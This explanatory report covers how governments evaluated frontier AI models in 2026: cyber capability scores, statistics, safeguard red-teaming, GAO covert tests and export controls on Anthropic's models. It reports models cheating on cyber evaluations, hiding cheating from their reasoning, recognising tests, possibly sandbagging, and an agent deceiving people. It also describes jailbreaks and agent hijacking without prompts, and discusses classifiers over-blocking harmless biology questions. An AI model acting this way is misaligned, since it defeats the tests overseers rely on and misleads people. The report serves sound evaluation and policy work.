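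In April 2026, UK AISI published results for Mythos Preview from what it later called pre-deployment testing. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing the whole range in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

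A model can also get the right answer without having the skill. Hamin and Edelman report that CAISI staff searched their old test records and found models looking up published solutions to hacking challenges and crashing servers with floods of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks on known web vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of the records contained a success achieved by cheating. On two other benchmarks, each type of cheating accounted for 0.3% of records or less.

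By July 2026, UK AISI had found that all five models in its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about it afterwards didn't work well, because they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The institute reviews records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge none of its published scores includes a successful cheat. Manual review takes time, however, and more capable models may cheat in ways that reviewers miss.

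### What ten attempts can show

A single success in ten attempts at a cyber range shows that a model can finish it, but ten failures are much weaker evidence that it can't.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.26, so ten failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

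A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92).

Real attempts are often not independent. If a model fails because it doesn't know some fact, it may fail the same way every time, and on a live network the first few failures could alert the defenders. The calculation fits better when an attacker searches for flaws in a private copy of the software, where nobody notices the failures.

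Success rates measured over a few attempts are also uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. If both versions had a true success rate of about 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so The Last Ones alone couldn't establish that the newer version was better. It probably was, because it also finished Cooling Tower three times in ten attempts, which no model had done before.

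More attempts would help, but each can use up to 100 million tokens. Counting steps gives more information per run, and better statistics can also help. NIST applied a different statistical model to the scores of 22 frontier models and found that, in many cases, it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

### Comparing the model with experts and other models

Evaluators can compare a model's score with that of human experts. The UK AI Security Institute reports that experts with a PhD or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology on its question sets. A model can therefore beat experts on such questions and still get many of them wrong.

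UK AISI assesses a model's cyber capability by its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The institute timed experts on over a third of its smaller tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later came out well above that trend.

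By that point the tasks were getting too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute keeps the limit that low so it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

CAISI mostly compares models with each other, and its published reports cover Chinese models with open weights. It tested these after release, when it could download them and run them on its own servers without the developer's cooperation. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint results on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's launch but before developer Moonshot AI's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

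| Model | Results published | Cyber scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | CVE-Bench 36.7%, Cybench 40.0% | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | CVE-Bench 50.5%, Cybench 40.0% | GPT-5 scored 65.6% and 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive about 32% | Overall close to GPT-5, about eight months older |
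| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive 39.3%, ExploitBench 21.4% | Cyber ability close to Claude Opus 4.6, about four months older |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ExploitBench 32% | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading US models |

The scores can't be compared down the column, because CAISI replaced its benchmarks as models improved. To put models on one scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, so it can compare two models that took somewhat different tests. On its charts, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

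A single overall score can hide differences between skills. CAISI found that Mythos Preview outscored GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the capture-the-flag set, 70.5% to 65.6%, but that gap is within the margin of error. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is especially uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not get as far as running code of its choice on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, but it finished the range in one of ten attempts.

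Sources disagree on how fast Chinese models are catching up. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro described a widening gap, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to US models much newer than GPT-5. The choice of tests could explain part of the disagreement, since CAISI used some private tests and developers may train on public ones, deliberately or not. Consistent with this, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a public software benchmark and by 19 on a private one from CAISI, though the two benchmarks also test different skills.

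UK AISI's results suggest that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing in cyber capabilities. The agency found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. It also placed GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6. CAISI had made the same match using different tasks, so the placement is probably about right.

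### Short access

Testers who get a model shortly before its launch can't run every benchmark, repeat each task many times and read thousands of pages of records in a few days, so they have to leave some of this work out. Cheating, which seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the independent testing group METR, makes the problem worse. UK AISI warned that pressure to move quickly could make careful checking difficult. The model being tested may also be unfinished, as the two versions of Mythos Preview illustrate.

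Evaluators can save some time by preparing tests in advance and automating what they can. The UK AI Security Institute has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining test budget where uncertainty is high. Another tool helps reviewers find the parts of a long record that need attention. Evaluators can also keep testing after release and correct their first estimate, but customers can already use the model by then.

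### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might even fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Neo Research, a research lab, found that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. The test environment can also reveal that a model is being tested. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put an agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member.

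If a model detects that it is taking a capability test, this mainly casts doubt on its failures. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break in, whether or not it detected that the network was fake. Detection is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it will deceive its operator, because good behaviour may be a response to the test.

None of these findings shows a model deliberately failing a government's capability test, but this would be hard to rule out. Testers can read a model's reasoning, but the models in UK AISI's cheating study often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they could presumably recognise a test without mentioning that either. More realistic tasks would help, as would comparing results across several kinds of test, since a model hiding an ability would have to do so consistently.

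An agent can also mistake the real world for a test and may then do things it would otherwise avoid. After the July incident, UK AISI could not establish to what extent the agent believed that the people it was deceiving were fictional.

### From a score to a risk judgement

Evaluators also have to judge what the scores mean outside the test. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no staff responding to attacks and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute plans to add active defences, which would make successful attacks stronger evidence of danger and would also make failures more informative.

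Three months later, it and CAISI reached nearly the same conclusion about Kimi K3, based on one completed attempt in ten, although their measurements showed that Kimi K3 was far weaker than the best American models. Such a conclusion shows only that a model meets a minimum level of capability. Two models that meet it can differ enormously in how often they succeed and against which targets.

Whether a model adds to the danger also depends on what attackers already have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* judged its model's contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial because open models could already do about as much. This comparison is sensible for one release, but if every developer compares its model with those already available, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total danger keeps growing. The baseline also changes quickly. Open models are four to seven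 months behind in cyber capabilities, so an ability that only one closed model has in spring may be free to download by autumn.

Evaluators can measure uplift most directly by giving people the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had beginners work on biology problems with or without AI models, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they also beat experts who could use only the internet.

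The AI often did better alone than when a beginner used it, so a benchmark score can be higher than what a beginner would achieve with the model. The gap may shrink as people get more practice. The study was also done entirely on computers, so it didn't test the hands-on skills needed to grow a virus in a laboratory.

In cybersecurity, *CyberDualEval* (2026) tries to measure how much an answer reduces the work left before misuse. It follows each of 430 vulnerabilities through three stages, from analysing the flaw to demonstrating it to writing a working exploit. Unlike a plain count of correct answers, its score gives more weight to a nearly finished exploit than to a general explanation. The score does not measure how many people would complete the remaining steps, or whether their targets would have installed the patch by then.

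There is little agreed guidance on how to interpret evaluation results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published best practices for evaluation in July, but they don't cover interpretation. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 ranks the model and describes its safeguards but doesn't estimate how much harm the model could do. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

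## How evaluators test a model's safeguards

Evaluators test a model's safeguards by trying to break through them, telling the developer how they did it, and trying again after the developer makes a change. This lets them estimate how much skill and time an attacker would need.

### Layers of protection

Developers use several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails, an approach called defence in depth. A safety classifier can still block a request that gets past the model's training to refuse.

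In account monitoring, the developer checks a user's conversations over time for signs of misuse or repeated attempts to get around the safeguards, and can ban the account. This is slower than a classifier but can detect patterns that no single message reveals.

Monitoring in turn depends on data retention, because staff can't study a jailbreak if the company has already deleted the conversation. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, a policy that hurt it with customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, so they get the other layers of safeguards without the monitoring that depends on retained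 data.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier blocks 95% of them. If the two fail independently, 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of harmful requests get through. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model's training is probably more likely to get past the classifier too. In the worst case, every request the classifier misses also gets past the model, and 5% get through, ten times as many. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as well as each layer.

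### Attack, report, fix, test again

CAISI and UK AISI went through this cycle with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and both companies published accounts of it that September. UK AISI explained in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it aimed to help governments better understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on a weakly protected one and then adapt it to the others. It also shared design documents, known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. Testers could tell from the scores whether a failed attempt had come close to working, while an ordinary attacker would learn only that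 it had failed.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one weakness let the testers bypass the classifiers entirely and that Anthropic patched it. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that exposed a deeper flaw, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. Later, the testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

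OpenAI's work with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. The teams met about once a week. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some classifiers. It also tested its monitoring system against universal jailbreaks the institute had found.

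CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent for a different danger, that an outsider could turn the agent against its user. It found two new security flaws that it at first thought attackers couldn't exploit, but when it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user was logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

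According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed that the full system had become substantially stronger by the end of the rapid testing period. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban a malicious user who tried. This conclusion is partly an inference, because OpenAI had switched off account bans so that the testers could work faster, and UK AISI therefore didn't show that a ban would come in time.

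Nearly all the detail comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that refers readers to the companies' posts, and UK AISI's statement does the same. Neither company published success rates from before and after the fixes, or the number of remaining faults. The accounts are still fairly credible on the main point, because a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to disclose that testers had repeatedly broken its main defence.

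They also suggest that a useful cycle takes months. UK AISI and OpenAI worked together for about three months. With weekly meetings, the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409 would leave time for about four rounds. A serious flaw like the one that made Anthropic restructure its safeguards could easily take longer than 30 days to fix.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

It matters a great deal whether a jailbreak is narrow, unlocking a single behaviour, or universal, working across many. A narrow jailbreak may be harmful, but an attacker who needs help with ten different steps would need other techniques for the rest. Testers have to try a technique on many tasks to tell which kind it is, because either kind can produce a single success.

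Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would. Government testers had found several universal jailbreaks in the company's 2025 classifiers, so the result suggests improvement. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published how many of those hours the government testers worked and how much access they had.

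Anthropic also describes a minor kind of jailbreak. The company sets its classifiers to block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that it considers probably harmless. An attacker who gets just past the classifiers usually gets answers only to requests in this margin. The model should not have answered them, but the answers are very unlikely to help anyone do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At the end of June, it classed every reported jailbreak of the model as minor, including the Amazon researchers' finding that had led to the export controls.

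A tester who reports a bypass and a company that replies that the model produced nothing dangerous can therefore both be right. To judge how serious the bypass is, an official has to read the answer and compare it with what other models would have given.

The company also decides where the margin ends and can change it. In June, Anthropic treated requests to find software vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked them. Fable 5.1 allows these requests but still blocks exploit development. Anthropic partly credits this change for the 60% drop in false alarms under its new cyber safeguards. So some of the improvement came from a change in what the rules block, and a tester using the June rules would count some permitted answers as failures.

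### The cost of false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Even if it also blocks all 100 harmful requests, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

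A classifier blocks f(1 − b) / (cb) harmless requests for each harmful one, where b is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the false-alarm rate and c is the share of harmful requests it catches. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a classifier that catches every harmful request has a ratio of about 100. Catching only 90% of them raises the ratio to about 111, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% lowers it to about 10. If only one request in a million were harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate would raise the ratio to about 10,000.

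With the original numbers, a blocked request has only about a 1% chance of being harmful. A company that banned users after a single blocked request would mostly ban innocent people, so it has to look for repeated blocks. This protects someone who asks about pathogens once out of curiosity, but not a virologist, whose requests will be blocked repeatedly.

Whether a wide margin is worthwhile depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If a safeguard blocks 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, blocking makes sense if answering the harmful request would do more than 100 times as much damage as one needless block. Sending the user to a weaker model limits the damage from a needless block, since a student who asks about cell division still gets an answer. An answer that helped someone make a biological weapon could cause catastrophic damage.

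Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its own tests had shown that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic didn't publish a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks. If the rate had been 1%, an 85% cut would leave about 15 harmless blocks for each harmful one.

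After the update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research. The company has since set up an access programme for biology. Vetted scientists presumably make harmful requests even more rarely than the public does, so the same filter would block more harmless requests for each harmful one. That is a good reason to loosen the filter for them.

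Safeguard tests can easily miss harmless requests that get blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test that only looked for harmful requests that got through. The 2025 accounts describe testers looking for those harmful requests, but don't mention anyone counting the harmless ones that were blocked.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested safeguards without telling the developers. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security or the economy. GAO published the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence*.

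GAO chose four of the most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for instance with refusals, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced usable attack information in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out the actions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*).

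The office withheld its prompts and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan. According to MeriTalk, it also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. Each platform was tested only once, on one scenario. A platform whose safeguards fail in only 5% of such attempts could still fail its single test, so one result is weak evidence of how often that platform fails. All four attempts succeeded, which is stronger evidence about the group. If each attempt had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 5% of the time, so a typical success rate far below one half is unlikely.

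IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans also contained mistakes. One proposed date didn't match the intended event, and other answers included inaccurate maps or failed to account for physical barriers. GAO didn't test every step. Its investigators had assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, so a less capable person might have found the same answers less useful.

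How much the AI added is even less clear. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but wrote that the platforms had turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what the same people could have done without a model. GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, so its claim about weeks or months isn't based on a measurement.

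All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, argued that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones, and that it moderates them differently. Paid American accounts may carry a lower risk on average, but an attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription.

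OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 responses through a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. The company identified three of the original responses as falling short of its policies, and the newer model refused the requests behind them. If those three were the only failures, ChatGPT followed the policies in more than 99% of the 325 responses, and GAO still got what it wanted. A model can therefore have a high refusal rate and still give a persistent user the few answers they need.

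GAO tested consumer models that were already on sale, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* identified as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests don't show whether government evaluators had missed these weaknesses before release. The evaluators may have found them and the companies launched anyway, or they may never have tried these scenarios, since CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The tests also don't show how well the much heavier filters on Fable 5 would have held up.

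GAO tested the finished service as customers use it, including the account monitoring that OpenAI had partly switched off for UK AISI. The monitoring did poorly. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors. UK AISI expected monitoring to stop an attacker in time. That may be right for biology, where companies watch more closely, but GAO's experience is a reason to test it directly.

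Covert testing can leave developers waiting for the details they need to improve their safeguards. CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws immediately, but Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounted that Anthropic was still asking GAO in October for details that would let it reproduce the spring results. Covert testing also can't replace pre-release assessment, because outsiders can't secretly test a model that only its developer has. It works better as a later check on whether the protections that testers saw before launch still hold for ordinary customers.

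### What standard a safeguard should meet

A rule that a model must have no jailbreaks would keep every frontier model off the market. GAO noted in an earlier overview of malicious use that NIST and others have found that nobody can fully secure an AI system. UK AISI's record of jailbreaks is consistent with that finding.

A more realistic rule would require that testers have found no universal jailbreak. Fable 5 met it at launch. But the result depends on how hard the testers look, so a developer that gave them three days and little access would find the rule easiest to meet. The rule would therefore have to specify a minimum testing time, the testers' expertise and their level of access.

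Regulators could instead set a minimum for the effort a successful attack takes. UK AISI took roughly this approach when it assessed OpenAI's safeguards, considering both how sophisticated the attack was and how many flags it triggered. If an attacker triggers 500 flags while developing a jailbreak and the company closes an account after 20, the attacker needs at least 25 accounts and has to stop the company from connecting them. The minimum should rise with the possible harm. An hour's work might be enough to protect an answer that any search engine gives, but it would be far too little for help with a pathogen.

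UK AISI has tried to show how test results can inform release decisions. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step evaluation plan. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case is useful because it requires the developer to state what the safeguards are supposed to prevent and why the evidence is sufficient. Someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and a developer that wants to launch is badly placed to decide that alone.

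The standard also has to apply to the versions customers use. If free and paid accounts have different moderation, or some customers have no data retention, testers should attack the version with the weakest safeguards. A standard that relies on classifiers and account bans makes little sense for an open model, which people can run without either.

How quickly a developer fixes flaws also matters, since some attacks will succeed under any of these standards. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one day, which limited how long anyone could have exploited them. But a fast fix helps only if the company learns of the problem, and it can't take back an answer that an attacker has already saved.

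At the end of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that governments had no common standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Commerce Department had already acted on a jailbreak without such a scale.

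## How export controls were used to stop a release

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 using a law Congress wrote for "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The law let officials act privately and within a day. Lawyers still disagree about whether it applies to a customer who types questions to a model on an American server.

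### The rules BIS used

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over dual-use exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commodities, software and "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. A company normally finds out whether it needs a licence by looking up its product on a public control list and checking the destination. In June 2026 the list gave little guidance on AI models. A Biden administration rule had added some model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it.

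BIS can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which does not depend on the list and takes effect without a published rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for China. They usually concern specific customers, and a public restriction often follows. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to approve a letter. S&P Global reported that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review.

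Secretary Lutnick cited two legal grounds in that letter. One comes from BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. The section defines a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, as work such as producing, operating or repairing military items in support of a military intelligence unit. But it also covers items meant for such a unit, so Commerce probably didn't have to show that Fable 5 would help anyone build a weapon.

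The other ground is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. The same section calls for an interagency process to identify those technologies, which must include a public comment period (FindLaw). An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, in a report the Miami Herald published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

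Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code (a program's human-readable instructions) to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an employer in California lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read controlled chip designs, that counts as exporting them to China. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

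### What the letter required

Lutnick addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere, according to the copy Bloomberg quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement also covered deemed exports.

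Export controls usually depend heavily on a person's country, and many items can go to Canada without a licence but not to China. The June letter removed that distinction, so a Canadian programmer needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer. Anthropic's own foreign employees needed it too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that barring these employees could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

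Anthropic could apply for a licence through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing portal, and mention the letter in the field for additional information, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Under § 744.22, an applicant must also report everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, a requirement poorly suited to customers such as law firms or students. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so it was unlikely to grant a licence, at least on paper. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it, and Anthropic's better hope was a second letter doing so.

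Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets the maximum criminal penalty for a wilful violation at a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine per violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS counted each foreign user as one violation, 10,000 users would expose Anthropic to $3 billion in civil fines at $300,000 each. Commerce can also bar a violator from exporting controlled items.

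Under the penalty provisions, Commerce may set standards that reduce a civil penalty for a violator with a record of cooperating with the government in disclosing the violation. But neither those provisions nor § 744.22 gives cooperation any role in deciding whether to impose or remove a licence requirement.

Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters reported that he cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. These accounts could both be true if the letter repeated the legal test without giving facts to show that it was met. Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. It had also reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order, but it had to guess at the connection.

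### Why everyone lost access

An IP address roughly indicates a user's location but not their citizenship. Anthropic could not have used it to tell a French student in Boston from her American roommate, so blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough.

Checking nationality was even harder for business customers, many of whom reach a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that an internal tool or an autonomous agent could pass along a foreign employee's request without anyone logging in to the AI platform. To comply, Anthropic would have needed nationality checks at its customers' companies as well as its own. It had no such system and faced a penalty for each violation, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models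 stayed available.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made the order's burden visible to American customers whom the letter didn't cover. But a cautious company with no interest in politics would probably also have shut down Fable 5. This argument is weaker for Mythos 5 because only a limited set of vetted organisations had access, though they would still have had to exclude their foreign staff.

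Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The new restrictions therefore fell heavily on people in allied countries and foreign residents of the United States. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Doubts about safeguards had prompted the order, and the institute was one of the few government bodies with experience of testing them.

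Anthropic later updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer presumed that the update was meant to comply with the directive. If Anthropic builds citizenship or nationality checks, a future order against foreign users might not shut out Americans, which would make it less disruptive and perhaps easier for officials to issue.

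### How much warning Anthropic had

Accounts of the events of Friday, June 12, begin at different times. Officials told Axios that, after Amazon reported a jailbreak on Thursday night, they spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday but failed to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., and both models were off by midnight, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

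HSF Kramer treats the 90 minutes as the time Commerce gave Anthropic to comply with the directive. According to the Anthropic source, officials set the 90-minute deadline in the phone call, and it expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. A request by phone presumably imposed no licence requirement, so Anthropic could lawfully refuse it. By the time the letter arrived, Anthropic had known for most of a day that officials were alarmed, and for about four hours that they wanted the models offline by a deadline. Once the letter imposed a legal duty, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply if HSF Kramer is right, and possibly no time if the Anthropic source is.

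The White House regards the earlier conversations with Anthropic as the real warning. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before launching Fable 5 and that officials had not objected. These accounts are compatible, since officials could have been content on June 9 but alarmed on June 11.

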